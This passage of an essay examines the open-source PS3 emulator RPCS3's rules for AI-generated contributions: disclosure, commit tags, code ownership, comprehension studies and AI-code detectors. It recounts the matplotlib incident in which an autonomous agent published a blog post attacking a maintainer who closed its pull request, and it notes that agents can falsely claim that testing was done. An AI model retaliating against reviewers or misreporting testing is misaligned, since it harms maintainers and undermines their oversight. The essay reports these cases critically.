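The developers at He and colleagues' company used the same kind of tools as the people who annoyed RPCS3, so the tools alone can't explain the different results. The company had interviewed its developers before hiring them and paid them to know its products. An employee who sends a careless PR also has to answer to colleagues if it breaks the build, while a stranger can just leave. Afroz and colleagues also found that some maintainers suspected people of farming contributions to pad their résumés. If so, those people benefit from a merged PR whether or not it helps the project.

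The company also employs both the people who save time with AI and the reviewers who lose it. If AI saves a thousand hours of writing code and adds three hundred hours of review, the company still saves seven hundred hours and can move people or money to review. RPCS3 gets none of the time that a stranger saves. Its maintainers can't assign that stranger to review, and few outsiders could do it anyway. Copying the company's use of AI reviewers and quick approvals would be risky for RPCS3, because a merged mistake reaches users almost at once.

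Better models will presumably reduce the share of AI PRs that don't work, but they may not shorten the queue. Baltes and colleagues describe what happened to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, which closed its bug bounty in January 2026 because of bogus AI-generated security reports. By October its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, found that the invented vulnerabilities had largely disappeared, but accurate reports were arriving in large numbers, often hundreds of lines long and repetitive. Stenberg doesn't call them slop, because the problems are real, and RPCS3's description wouldn't cover them either if their senders had checked and understood them. On the Linux kernel's security list, different people were running the same AI tools and reporting the same bugs. If ten Mac owners each had an agent fix the same fault in RPCS3, and all ten fixes worked, the team's one macOS user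 would still have to deal with ten PRs to merge one.

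## What contributors must disclose

Contributors to RPCS3 must state in the PR description which parts of the change AI generated and what testing or review a person did before submitting it. The team doesn't ask for the name of the tool or the prompts, and it doesn't exempt small amounts of AI code. For instance, a contributor might say that a coding agent wrote one new function, which they read and then tested by playing two affected games for an hour each on a Mac.

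The request for testing details is unusual. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 AI policies, nearly half of which require disclosure. Those policies mostly require contributors to describe how they used AI, name the tool or state how much they used it. Human testing isn't among the disclosures the paper lists, though many projects require it separately. For RPCS3, the testing details are probably the more useful half of the rule, because one person does most of the macOS testing and it helps to know that a contributor has already run the change on a Mac, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

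### Who has to disclose

On X, the team threatened to ban anyone who submitted AI slop without disclosing it. The disclosure sentence in the README applies only to "Pull requests opened by AI agents or automated tools". Read literally, it doesn't cover someone who asks an LLM for a fix, pastes it into their copy of RPCS3 and opens the PR themselves on GitHub's website. They would have to disclose the same code if a coding agent opened the PR for them, even though it would take just as long to review either way.

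The team probably didn't intend this. It had complained about people who send code they don't understand, and many of them presumably open their own PRs. Its replies on X were about people who don't disclose AI use, and it announced the rules as guidelines for submitting AI-generated code, without mentioning who opens the PR. The team also asks in that sentence which parts are AI-generated, which would be odd if it meant only PRs produced entirely by an agent. TweakTown reported that contributors must disclose any use of AI, which is broader than the rule's wording but closer to what the team had been posting.

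There are also reasons to read the rule literally. The team wrote the README after the argument on X, so it may have narrowed the rule on purpose, and newcomers can't be expected to search old replies for a requirement the README omits. Someone banned for not disclosing a fix they had pasted in themselves could fairly complain that they had followed the written rule. Still, disclosing takes a sentence or two, so anyone who submits LLM-written code to RPCS3 should do it.

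The team could easily fix the wording. Deno, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, has a clearer rule, quoted by Hora and colleagues: anyone who uses AI tools "to help write your contribution" must disclose this in the PR description, whether a person or a tool opens the PR.

### Four cases

A contributor who uses AI only for research has nothing to disclose on either reading, because no part of the PR is AI-generated. For example, they might ask an LLM what a stretch of a game's SPU code does, check the answer, and write the fix themselves. The README explicitly permits this. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, has a stricter disclosure rule, which covers "All AI usage in any form".

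RPCS3's rule doesn't clearly cover a contributor who types in a fix that an LLM designed. Any mistakes may then be the model's even though a person wrote every line, so mentioning the LLM would help the reviewer, especially where Sony's manuals don't help. If a PR depends on a claim about how the console behaves, the reviewer will want to know whether the claim came from a test on real hardware or from a chatbot.

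Autocomplete during a refactor is a milder case, and the RPCS3 team presumably doesn't mind it, since they regard refactoring as a normal use of LLMs. Other projects disagree about whether contributors must disclose it. Drupal, a system for building websites, exempts single-line suggestions but requires contributors to disclose entire AI-generated functions. Godot presumes that a change of under 15 lines is trivial. Kornia, a computer vision library, has contributors choose between three levels of AI involvement, and the middle level, "AI-assisted", includes autocomplete and refactoring.

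Drupal's disclosure threshold would work well for RPCS3. A programmer who accepts a suggestion for the end of a line they were about to type has nothing useful to report. If an agent reorganises forty files, the reviewer has to check that they all still behave as before, and should know how the contributor checked. People may forget to mention autocomplete anyway. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026), a study of how developers on GitHub mention ChatGPT and Copilot, suggests that people are less likely to "admit" using Copilot because it is inside the editor.

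The third case, an LLM-written fix that a person submits, is unclear from the README and the posts on X. The contributor should disclose it, and saying only "made with AI" isn't enough. The *AI Usage Policy* of the budgeting app Actual Budget used to include a model disclosure saying that the contributor had drafted the first version with Claude, then reviewed and edited it. Even that would be not quite enough for RPCS3, because it doesn't identify the AI-written parts or mention any testing.

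The README requires disclosure when an agent opens the PR, but it also bars autonomous agents from submitting code or comments in a contributor's place. An agent that finds a bug and opens a PR without anyone's approval therefore breaks the rules, even if it describes its work honestly. The two rules are compatible if the first is meant for people who check an agent's work and then tell it to open the PR. Those people should personally write the part about testing, since an agent can easily claim that somebody played the game.

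### Descriptions and commit tags

Hora and colleagues found that disclosures appear most often in the PR description. The main alternative is the commit message, a note that the version-control system Git stores with each recorded change. Contributors can end it with a tag, a line in a fixed format that software can search for. Every copy of the code includes the commit messages, but PR descriptions stay on GitHub, so someone who copied RPCS3's code to another site would lose the disclosures unless they also copied the PRs.

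RustPython requires contributors to name the AI tool they used and say how much it did. Their commits also need an "Assisted-by" tag with the agent and model version. They must not use the "Co-authored-by" tag, which many coding agents add by default and which lists the AI as an author.

The Python library Requests is stricter about tags. Contributors may use LLMs, but they "must remove any LLM co-author tags" and take ownership of every line. The rule doesn't stop them from mentioning AI in the PR description.

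Some other projects have rules similar to those of Requests. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the instruction files that projects write for agents. Among projects with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibited AI attribution and 3.5% required it. For PR descriptions, however, about 6% required disclosure and 2% prohibited it. Many projects that object to AI credits in their permanent history may therefore welcome disclosure of AI use during review.

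Linux kernel contributors disclose AI use with tags, which the kernel's developers argued about at length in July 2026. Their rule had called for "Assisted-by" followed by the agent's name and model version. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* now calls only for "Assisted-by: LLM", plus the names of any specialised analysis tools. An AI agent may not add the separate "Signed-off-by" tag, because only a person can legally certify that they have the right to submit the code.

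### Why maintainers want to know

The main argument for disclosure is that it helps reviewers decide which code to check more carefully. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how open-source projects govern AI contributions, calls this "review calibration". A maintainer who knows a model wrote a function can look for invented behaviour and ask whether anybody ran the code. Without disclosure, maintainers have to guess whether a model wrote it, as Godot's were doing several times a day.

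In the kernel debate, the senior maintainer Greg KH (2026) defended the tag on these grounds. He wanted to know "how do I review this patch" and didn't care about statistics or what the tag was called. Laurent Pinchart, another developer, used the information to prioritize patches, though he didn't need it in a tag.

Stoakes (2026), who also reviews kernel code, argued on the mailing list that disclosure lets reviewers raise the subject without accusing anyone. Maintainers who accuse a contributor of using an LLM risk an angry denial, and he once had a very unpleasant experience in what he considered a blatant case.

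The other argument for disclosure is about copied code. LLMs sometimes reproduce parts of their training data almost word for word, and some of that code may have a licence incompatible with version 2 of the GNU General Public License, which covers most of RPCS3's files. For an emulator, the worst case would presumably be code that a model had memorised from Sony's own software. If a problem came to light, the team could start by checking the changes recorded as AI-written.

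Krzysztof Kozlowski, another kernel developer, doubted that anyone would use such a record. He asked whether the project would really revert every tagged commit if a court ruled against code from some model. It probably wouldn't. A record would be more useful for a narrower problem, such as one model reproducing one file, but then the team would want to know which model was used. The kernel's shorter tag no longer includes the model's name, and RPCS3 never asked for it. The copying argument therefore gives RPCS3's rule only modest support.

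### Does disclosure invite prejudice?

Kozlowski also complained that seeing the tag on a reasonable contribution set his "spider-senses tingling" and prejudiced him unnecessarily. His trust depended on the person, whatever tool they used.

Some experiments support him. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) summarises three earlier studies that found a penalty. In one, at a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who had used AI 9% less competent. That penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. In another, which predates LLMs, engineers rejected patches more often when they were labelled as machine-written.

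Butler and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 447 engineers at Microsoft in late 2025. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the commit message said the author had used AI, and whether the author was junior or senior. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, and the results ruled out a penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company. The junior label did lower ratings.

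This is good evidence that prejudice against AI use isn't inevitable, but it may not apply to RPCS3. Nearly 98% of the Microsoft engineers generated code with AI, and they were reviewing an exercise. The researchers didn't check whether participants had noticed the label. RPCS3's maintainers had recently reverted AI-written changes and were insulting "AI bros" in public, so they would probably be more suspicious of a stranger's PR that disclosed AI use.

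*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) studied 14,300 commits to real projects, all of which mentioned AI tools. Commits that explicitly credited AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments than the others, but the tone of the responses stayed neutral. That looks more like extra scrutiny than hostility. Neither Kraishan's comment counts nor the Microsoft ratings measure how much disclosure changes the chance of a merge, which is what contributors would most want to know.

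Disclosure is also meant to prompt closer scrutiny. That scrutiny becomes prejudice when a reviewer has checked the code, found nothing wrong and still marks it down. Scrutiny and prejudice are hard to tell apart in practice, because a busy maintainer may never check the code. According to TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*, kernel maintainers may review tool-assisted work at lower priority or reject it without detailed review. Honest disclosure can therefore put a careful contributor at a disadvantage, which is unfair even if the policy saves maintainers time overall.

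### Does it reward concealment?

Contributors have a reason to hide their AI use if disclosing it counts against them and nobody can prove it when they stay silent. The kernel developer Vlastimil Babka made this argument for dropping the tag. He wrote that the rule "penalizes those who disclose", because people can deny using an LLM however obvious the signs are. Kozlowski expected all slop to be submitted without a tag.

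Many contributors seem not to disclose AI use. In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) measured disclosure from January to September 2026. In eight comparison projects outside quantum computing, the median share of PRs that disclosed AI use was 4.56%, although all eight projects requested disclosure in their PR templates. In quantum computing projects, where only 3 of 11 did so, the median was 0.43%. Actual use must be far higher, since 715 of 917 people in the researchers' survey of the quantum community said they used AI for quantum tasks. The survey doesn't show how many of them left this out of a PR, and some may have disclosed it in a form the researchers didn't count.

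Kraishan reports much higher rates of disclosure, but collected the commits by searching for the names of AI tools and related phrases, so people who never mentioned AI weren't in the sample. Of those commits, 29.5% explicitly credited AI, and the share rose from near zero in early 2024 to 40% in late 2025. The rate was 80.5% for Claude and 9.0% for Copilot. Users' honesty surely doesn't explain all of that gap, and much of it probably exists because some agents add a credit automatically.

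Suppose a project receives 100 PRs, 60 of them contain AI-written code, and contributors disclose it in 20 of those 60. Of the 80 PRs without a disclosure, 40 contain AI-written code, so a maintainer who assumed that no disclosure meant no AI would be wrong half the time. A member of Python's core team similarly argued in *I am concerned about LLM code in Python*, a thread on the language's forum, that reviewers now have to assume AI tools were involved in every PR.

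Stoakes replied to the kernel sceptics that "Some information > no information". In the example, the maintainer still learns something true about 20 PRs. He added that people would take removing the rule as permission to do whatever they liked. Greg KH was content to ask contributors he suspected, and said that if they lied, that was their responsibility.

Both replies work best for people who expect to contribute again, since they have a reputation to lose. Someone who sends RPCS3 one generated patch and never returns has little to fear from a ban. For everyone else, the team's promise on X not to ban people who disclose makes honesty the safer choice. The open-source group Linebender also encourages early disclosure by warning that reviewers won't be happy with someone who admits to using an LLM only after being prodded.

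### Free advertising

The objection that most affected the kernel was about advertising. If every commit names the model used, a famous project's history fills with product names. On Python's forum, a poster in *Should Claude Code's usage be described in the code/docs somewhere?* compared the credits to product placement and predicted that companies would start counting the PRs they had assisted in prominent projects.

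Corbet (2026) circulated Christian Brauner's patch, which shortened the kernel's tag. Brauner argued that the model names gave proprietary software companies free advertising and provided "little or no useful information". Corbet said that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags from patches, and asked whether the change would stop this. Another developer, Theodore Ts'o, gave a practical reason to make model names optional: some contributors may be using unreleased products whose names are secret.

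RPCS3 avoids the problem, because contributors can describe which parts AI wrote without naming a product.

### When nearly everyone uses AI

The last objection is that disclosure stops being informative once nearly all code is AI-assisted. Chehab (2026), another kernel developer, saw no difference between tagging an LLM and tagging a compiler or a favourite search engine. He wanted a proper patch that passed his review, whatever process produced it.

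If 95 PRs in 100 carry a tag that records only whether someone used AI, a reviewer can't use it to decide which ones to read first. Hildenbrand (2026) had a related complaint that the kernel's tag gave him no idea how the contributor had used the LLM, which was what he cared about. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet, suggested listing the uses in brackets after the tag, such as design, code generation or tests, and had found it easy to teach an agent to do so.

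RPCS3's rule works better here. Even if AI writes part of every PR, some contributors will have played the affected games and others won't have started the emulator. Reviewers can use that information, provided it is true.

Actual Budget has gone further. In July 2026 its policy still told people to disclose when AI had generated a "significant portion" of their work, but by early December it had removed that section. It now requires a short summary in the contributor's own words, not written by AI, and proof that the change works. For any change that affects the app, the proof must be a video or before-and-after screenshots, and maintainers won't review the PR without it.

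RPCS3 could ask for something similar, such as a video of the affected game before and after the fix. That would help its macOS tester with both handwritten and AI-generated PRs. It would take more effort than a disclosure, and a video of one game wouldn't show whether the change had broken another.

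## What it means to own and understand submitted code

The RPCS3 team expects contributors to "fully own and understand all code they submit", but its README doesn't explain how anyone would check. "Own" presumably means taking responsibility for the code, since holding the copyright wouldn't help anyone debug it. That could require contributors to explain a change, test it, answer questions during review and fix faults found later.

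Of these, the README mentions only testing, in a complaint about "untested" slop and a question about what testing a person did. The rest is inference from what the words normally mean. matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, is a little more specific. jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) quotes a matplotlib maintainer who wrote that new code needs a human in the loop "who can demonstrate understanding of the changes".

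### One change to the macOS build

Suppose, hypothetically, that a game runs slowly on Macs because their larger memory pages make RPCS3 keep resending textures that haven't changed. A contributor has a coding agent write a patch that compares each texture with the last copy sent and skips it if they match, and the game then runs smoothly.

To explain the patch, the contributor would have to say why large pages cause the slowdown and why it is safe to skip a texture. A good explanation would also mention that comparing textures takes processor time, so the patch might slow down a game that actually changes its textures in every frame. A commenter on Slashdot (2026) proposed a similar standard, saying they wouldn't call code pure AI code if a person can explain every line, even if the AI's output was unchanged.

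That standard is sensible, but someone can explain every line and still misjudge how the change fits the project. In *AI agent seemingly tries to shame open source developer*, a thread on the Godot engine's forum, a developer described PRs from an agent that were "right in a vacuum" but a bad idea in context. They reminded the developer of PRs from keen newcomers who don't know the reasons for certain design decisions.

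Testing the texture patch would mean playing the affected game on a Mac with and without the patch, then trying a few other games, preferably including one that constantly changes its textures. If the patch changes code shared by all versions of RPCS3, somebody should also run it on Windows or Linux. A contributor who owns only a Mac can say that they couldn't test it on those systems.

Reviewers need an explanation of how a patch works as well as test results. Nobody will play more than 3,500 games to check one patch, so reviewers have to use the explanation to work out how the patch will affect untested games. Testing is still necessary because a convincing account of Sony's hardware may be wrong.

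During review, a maintainer might ask what happens if an SPU writes to a texture while the emulator is comparing it. "I'm not sure, I'll check" is a good answer. Pasting the question into an LLM and posting whatever comes back is much less useful, because the maintainer could have done that too.

Two months after the merge, a player might report that faces flicker in another game and trace the fault to this patch. Someone who fully owns the code would investigate, or at least help the team decide whether to revert it. RPCS3's elad335 did this when he repaired a function after his own earlier PR.

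This is the hardest part to demand of volunteers. People lose interest or get new jobs, and other developers were fixing their bugs long before LLMs existed. The README sets no penalty for leaving. It is more realistic to expect contributors to stay through the review and leave code that someone else can repair. In *All My Hobbies Are Getting Slopped Up, And It’s Exhausting*, Person (2026) blames vibe coding for filling hobby communities with "drive-by, unserious, and unmaintained software". A contributor who abandoned a patch they never understood would bring the same problem into RPCS3.

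### Could they have written it without AI?

The README permits AI for research and reverse engineering but doesn't mention writing code. Techopedia's *Popular PlayStation 3 Emulator Devs Push Back On Low-Quality AI Code Submissions* added "development" to the permitted uses, which is a reasonable guess about what the team meant but isn't in the text. PPSSPP's developers added "coding" when they adapted the rules. The RPCS3 team promised on X not to ban people who disclose AI code, which would make little sense if the README had banned all such code.

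The team doubted that competent people would need AI, claiming in a reply that PC Gamer quotes that anyone who fully understands a fix could write it without help.

This is true in a weak sense, since someone who understands every line of the texture patch could close the file and, given enough time, write something equivalent. But understanding a solution is usually easier than finding one. A programmer might follow the patch and still never have thought of comparing textures. Code review depends on this difference, because maintainers regularly approve good ideas that hadn't occurred to them.

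Being able to write the code by hand also isn't much of a reason to do it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had people write short Java methods. They took almost 25 minutes on average by hand and under 15 with an LLM.

A person who couldn't have written any part of a patch unaided probably doesn't understand it well enough to vouch for it. However, someone who knows Apple's graphics system thoroughly but writes poor C++ might spot a mistake in a patch they could never have written.

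### How well people understand code that AI wrote for them

Oertel and colleagues' experiment measured understanding as well as speed. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one method by hand and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in code for all three tasks and asked the participants to find them. They hadn't told the participants about this test beforehand, so nobody had studied the code for it.

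Participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written, 80% in code they had produced with the LLM and 66.9% in code they had never seen. After adjustment for differences such as programming skill, they took about 33 seconds to find each fault in their own code, 42 in the LLM-assisted code and 87 in the unseen code.

A maintainer who opens a stranger's PR is in roughly the same position as someone reading the unseen code, but knows the project much better. A contributor who prompted an LLM, tried the result and corrected it may therefore know things about the patch that the reviewer doesn't. This advantage seems to depend on effort, since participants who kept more of the LLM's lines took longer to find faults, as did those who copied more of the task description into their prompts.

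Participants also didn't use the time they had saved to check the code more carefully. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how they verified handwritten and LLM-assisted code, and ten admitted to checking LLM-assisted code only superficially. One of them explained, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." If code checked this way were submitted to RPCS3, somebody else would probably have to fix its problems.

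*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent, which is closer to what RPCS3's contributors are likely to use. Fifty-four computer science students built a browser game similar to tic-tac-toe, half with an agent that edited their files and half with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished faster and made fewer mistakes, but scored much lower on questions about what their own code contained and did.

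The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did only slightly better than the others, even though they started from better code. Once the researchers controlled for code quality, the earlier agent users did worse.

Novices using the agent produced code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less. A good patch is therefore weaker evidence to a maintainer of its sender's ability than it used to be.

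Reading the agent's edits may help students understand the code. The seven who approved edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while the six who accepted edits automatically by sending another prompt averaged 62%. But both groups were tiny, and the first had also done better on a quiz beforehand. The first group's average was still below the chatbot group's.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how well 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, the AI company that published the trial, the group with AI averaged 50% on a quiz right after the task, compared with 67% for the group that coded by hand. The gap was largest on debugging questions, and debugging is the skill a contributor most needs when a merged patch breaks a game.

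Scores varied widely around the averages. Four people who left all the coding to the AI scored 39%, while two who had it generate code and then asked follow-up questions about it scored 86%. Two people are too few to establish much, but they are a counterexample to the idea that people only understand code they have written.

*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) found that AI did no measurable harm to understanding. Fifteen graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot they worked faster and passed more tests, but their comprehension scores stayed about the same. After writing, the students who understood the code better went back to look at it 4.7 times as often as the others. Oertel and colleagues also cite a 21-person study that found no major difference in comprehension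 between people with and without AI.

These studies were small and mostly involved students working with small programs. RPCS3 is far larger and more unusual than the programs they tested. The models were also much weaker than current ones. Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Oertel and colleagues used a model small enough to run on their own hardware. Contributors today can often get a working patch without reading any of it, which could make their understanding worse. But Oertel and colleagues suggest that better models might also write code that is closer to what developers expect and therefore easier to follow.

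The evidence supports RPCS3 in requiring contributors to understand their code as well as show that it works, because people can now easily produce working code without understanding it. It doesn't support assuming that everyone who uses AI lacks that understanding.

### Hypocrisy and gatekeeping

A critic accused RPCS3's developers of secretly using AI themselves. Even if that were true, a developer or outside contributor who had an agent write code and understood the result would meet the README's standard. The developers would be hypocrites if they submitted AI code they didn't understand, or hid AI use that they expected outside contributors to disclose.

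Regular developers probably get an easier review than strangers. Their colleagues have watched them fix their own mistakes for years, which is a good reason to trust them more and has little to do with AI.

Other critics saw the rule as a barrier to people who want to help. Some asked whether contributors should have to know how to code, or just be motivated. One proposed that projects include instruction files telling contributors' agents to write tests and meet certain standards, so that people who can't program could send better PRs. This would take RPCS3 little effort and might reduce simple mistakes. But an agent can't test a game that its user doesn't own, and the most troublesome emulator bugs often appear only when someone plays.

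The usual objection to AI-generated pull requests is that maintainers can prompt a model themselves. That objection is weaker if the contributor has spent a weekend narrowing down the fault on a Mac that the maintainer doesn't have. In that case, the findings may well be more useful than the patch, and the contributor can send them without any code.

The README already tells people who don't code that the best way to help is to test games and report bugs. RPCS3 has one macOS tester, so a careful report that names the first build in which a game broke is a real contribution. A maintainer can then fix the bug by hand or with an agent, and will understand the fix either way.

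Still, the rule may put off some people whose work would have been useful. In an online discussion of AI slop, one programmer said an agent had added a feature to an open-source program for them in about an hour. It worked perfectly, but the programmer kept it private for fear of burdening the maintainers or getting yelled at. Others suggested opening an issue to request the feature and mentioning how quickly an LLM had built it, which seems like good advice. RPCS3's README similarly invites anyone who is unsure to talk to the team first, but some newcomers will be reluctant to do so after the insults on X.

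### Working code that nobody can explain

PlayStation 5 emulation is a useful test of how far people can get without this kind of understanding. *PS5 emulation has gotten an AI turbocharge. So what now?* (Fenlon, 2026) describes extremely fast progress, mainly because of AI. By October, the emulator KytyPS5 had nearly 600 forks (separate copies that people can change as they like), and its rival SharpEmu had more than 500. Many people were having Claude work on a fork just to get one game running better. SharpEmu's lead developer reported that a game that had shown only a yellow screen a week or two earlier now had the most accurate visuals yet.

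The forks have been harder to combine. A member of the community's Discord complained that it was "really hard to merge these large changesets" and keep the emulator's design on course. Fenlon couldn't tell whether the work on individual games was improving the main emulators, although SharpEmu at least was making steady progress.

So people can get a game running with code they can't explain, and a player who only wants to play that game has little reason to care. But RPCS3 has to run the whole library with one program, and it includes no hacks for particular games. It also has to translate code for the PlayStation 3's Cell processor, a difficulty that PlayStation 5 emulators mostly avoid because that console's processor is much like a PC's. If RPCS3 merged the texture patch without anyone understanding it, the maintainers would have to work it out from scratch when another game started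 to flicker.

A strict reading of the rule would also exclude some harmless patches. Suppose a Mac owner's agent fixes a two-line mistake, and any maintainer can see at a glance that the fix is right. The maintainer's understanding ought to be enough, even though the contributor can't explain the fix. For a change to several hundred lines, the maintainer would have to do far more work to reach that understanding.

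### Who has to do the talking

The README oddly counts code as communication, along with code comments and GitHub comments, and requires all of it to come from the human contributor. The rule specifically excludes an agent "acting autonomously", which suggests that it is meant to keep out agents that send work nobody has checked. Requiring a person to type the code would be a broader rule, because it would ban AI-written code altogether.

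Code comments are notes that the compiler ignores, and they can stay in the source code for years after everyone has forgotten the PR. If an agent adds a comment to the texture patch with an invented claim that games never change a texture in a certain way, a later developer may rely on it and break something else. Contributors should therefore check an agent's comments as carefully as its code, and delete those that add nothing. Balepur and colleagues found that agent users understood their code better when fewer of its lines were comments, but this result was exploratory and the comments may not have been the cause.

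GitHub comments are partly a way to find out what the contributor knows. A developer in *An open discussion on the AI activity on the Godot repo*, another thread on Godot's forum, complained that colleagues at work were replying with AI output. The colleagues' questions had also got worse. Instead of describing the original problem, they asked about a different one they had ended up with after a long session with an LLM. If a contributor did the same on a PR, the maintainer would have to work back through all that to find the original problem.

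matplotlib had a much stranger experience in February 2026. As Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, recounts, an account called crabby-rathbun opened a PR that offered a minor performance improvement. The account belonged to an AI agent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the PR, because the issue it addressed was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh for gatekeeping and linked to it from the PR, adding, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." An apology post followed.

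The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator had set the agent up to find projects, write code and open PRs by itself, with very little daily guidance. A file describing its personality included instructions to have strong opinions and not back down. The operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

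Willison noted that some people doubted the agent had acted alone, since anyone could easily prompt a bot to publish such an attack. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh examined the agent's activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. That is good evidence that nobody was typing each message, but, as Shambaugh acknowledged, someone could have told the agent earlier to retaliate against people who rejected its code.

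A maintainer can't settle everything by reading the code once, so "Judge the code, not the coder" falls short as a principle, though it is a reasonable objection to RPCS3's rules too. Someone has to answer questions and come back when the change breaks something, and no identifiable person was behind crabby-rathbun to do either. Shambaugh argued that people normally behave well partly because they have a reputation to lose, and that an untraceable agent has none.

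In a later GitHub comment, the agent argued that its operator was not responsible, since an operator can do little to an agent except add to its instructions. This is a bad argument, because the operator could have switched the agent off.

RPCS3's rule gives maintainers a simple reason to close an agent's PR and stop replying, though it wouldn't stop the agent from publishing an attack on its own blog. The rule fits awkwardly with the README's allowance for PRs "opened by AI agents" unless a person checks the agent's work first.

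Some people set an agent to watch for review comments, change the code and reply within minutes. That would break RPCS3's rule, even if a person had approved the original PR. A contributor would follow the rules if they read the maintainer's comment, had the agent revise the patch, tested it again and then replied personally. The team could make this clear by adding that an agent may open a PR, but a person must approve its description and write every reply.

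The README doesn't mention translation, which matters to contributors who write little English. Its wording seems to allow translation, since the contributor still decides what to say and the tool isn't acting autonomously. Asking an LLM to turn rough notes into a polished PR description is riskier, because it may add claims the contributor never made, such as that the patch was thoroughly tested. Maintainers may also be suspicious, because Godot's maintainers have so often heard contributors cite poor English as an excuse.

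A contributor can avoid most of these problems by writing the whole message in their own language, translating it, and posting both versions so that readers can check any odd sentence against the original. Broken English would usually be fine too, because a maintainer learns more from "I play two hours on Mac, no crash" than from a page of fluent text by someone who never ran the game.

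## How undisclosed AI code is spotted and punished

When a user on X asked how the RPCS3 team could be sure it wasn't rejecting human work, the team answered that nobody could handwrite code as bad as the slop it was receiving. As a detection method, this means treating code as AI-written if it is bad enough.

The method probably works for the worst PRs. A beginner who misunderstands the Cell processor is unlikely to write 600 lines of tidy, well-commented C++ that call functions RPCS3 doesn't have. But the team hardly needs to know who wrote such code, because it can reject the PR for not working.

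Good AI code would pass this test, although contributors are supposed to disclose that too. The test will also catch less AI code as models improve. De Icaza (2026), who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that AI-generated fixes for the library went from "flat-out wrong" to roughly right over the past year.

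The team also rarely finds out when it is mistaken, since a wrongly accused contributor can do little except deny the accusation. Feeling certain is a poor guide to being right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged LLM-written statements about what code does. They were right about 74% of the correct statements but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally confident in both cases. They were looking for errors rather than signs of AI, so the result is only a general reason for caution.

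### Signs of AI in the code

Some agents identify themselves by adding a co-author line to the commit message, linking to their maker's site in the PR description, or posting from a bot account. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) used such marks to find 2.8 million agent-written PRs. However, a contributor who wants to hide an agent's work can delete a co-author line in seconds. The marks may also be wrong. A commenter on GamingOnLinux complained that GitHub had credited Copilot on PRs that involved no LLM.

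Without these marks, a detector has to rely on style. Researchers train detectors on samples of human and AI code, which differ in features such as variable names, layout and comments. These detectors can score well on code similar to their training samples. *LLMSniffer* (Dihan and Muhtasim, 2026) presents a detector that was right 78% of the time on one standard collection of samples and almost 95% on another.

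Detectors do much worse on unfamiliar code. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on solutions to algorithm problems in Python, Java and C++. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most of its targets and raises few false alarms. The average was 0.63 on similar problems in the same languages. It fell to 0.20 on research code and general-purpose software in those languages, well below the 0.46 from random guessing on the whole test. A detector trained on C++ algorithm problems would face a similar mismatch on RPCS3's code.

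Orel and colleagues also trained detectors on more varied code. The best one flagged about 97% of ordinary AI code as at least partly AI-written, but it also flagged 23% of human code. It missed more AI code, 7%, when the model had been prompted or trained to imitate human code. When an LLM had completed or rewritten a person's code, the detector usually classified the result as entirely AI-written. That mistake would matter little to RPCS3, which wants AI involvement disclosed whether the code is partly or entirely AI-written.

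The false accusations are more worrying. In the harder test, all the detectors mislabeled certain human samples as AI, but they never all missed the same AI sample. The researchers found nothing LLM-like about those human samples, which differed from the human code in the training data. Code that emulates an SPU would probably look unusual too.

A maintainer could instead ask an LLM whether AI wrote the code. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested eight models this way on solutions to 18 programming problems. GPT-5-mini was right 76% to 96% of the time, depending on which AI tool had written the code. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 33% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling GPT-5-mini which features to examine first made it less accurate.

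Djire also tested three purpose-built detectors. Two of them labelled almost everything as AI, and the third, GPT-Zero, was right only 52% to 58% of the time. He blames the detectors' age, but the code samples came from a collection published in early 2024, when the detectors were also fairly new. The detectors may never have worked well outside their original tests. *MultiAIGCD* (2025) offers better evidence about new models, because it tested detectors on code from a model left out of their training data. The best score was 0.92, on code from GPT-4o, and the detectors did worst on code from Llama and o3-mini.

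### Signs of AI in the pull request

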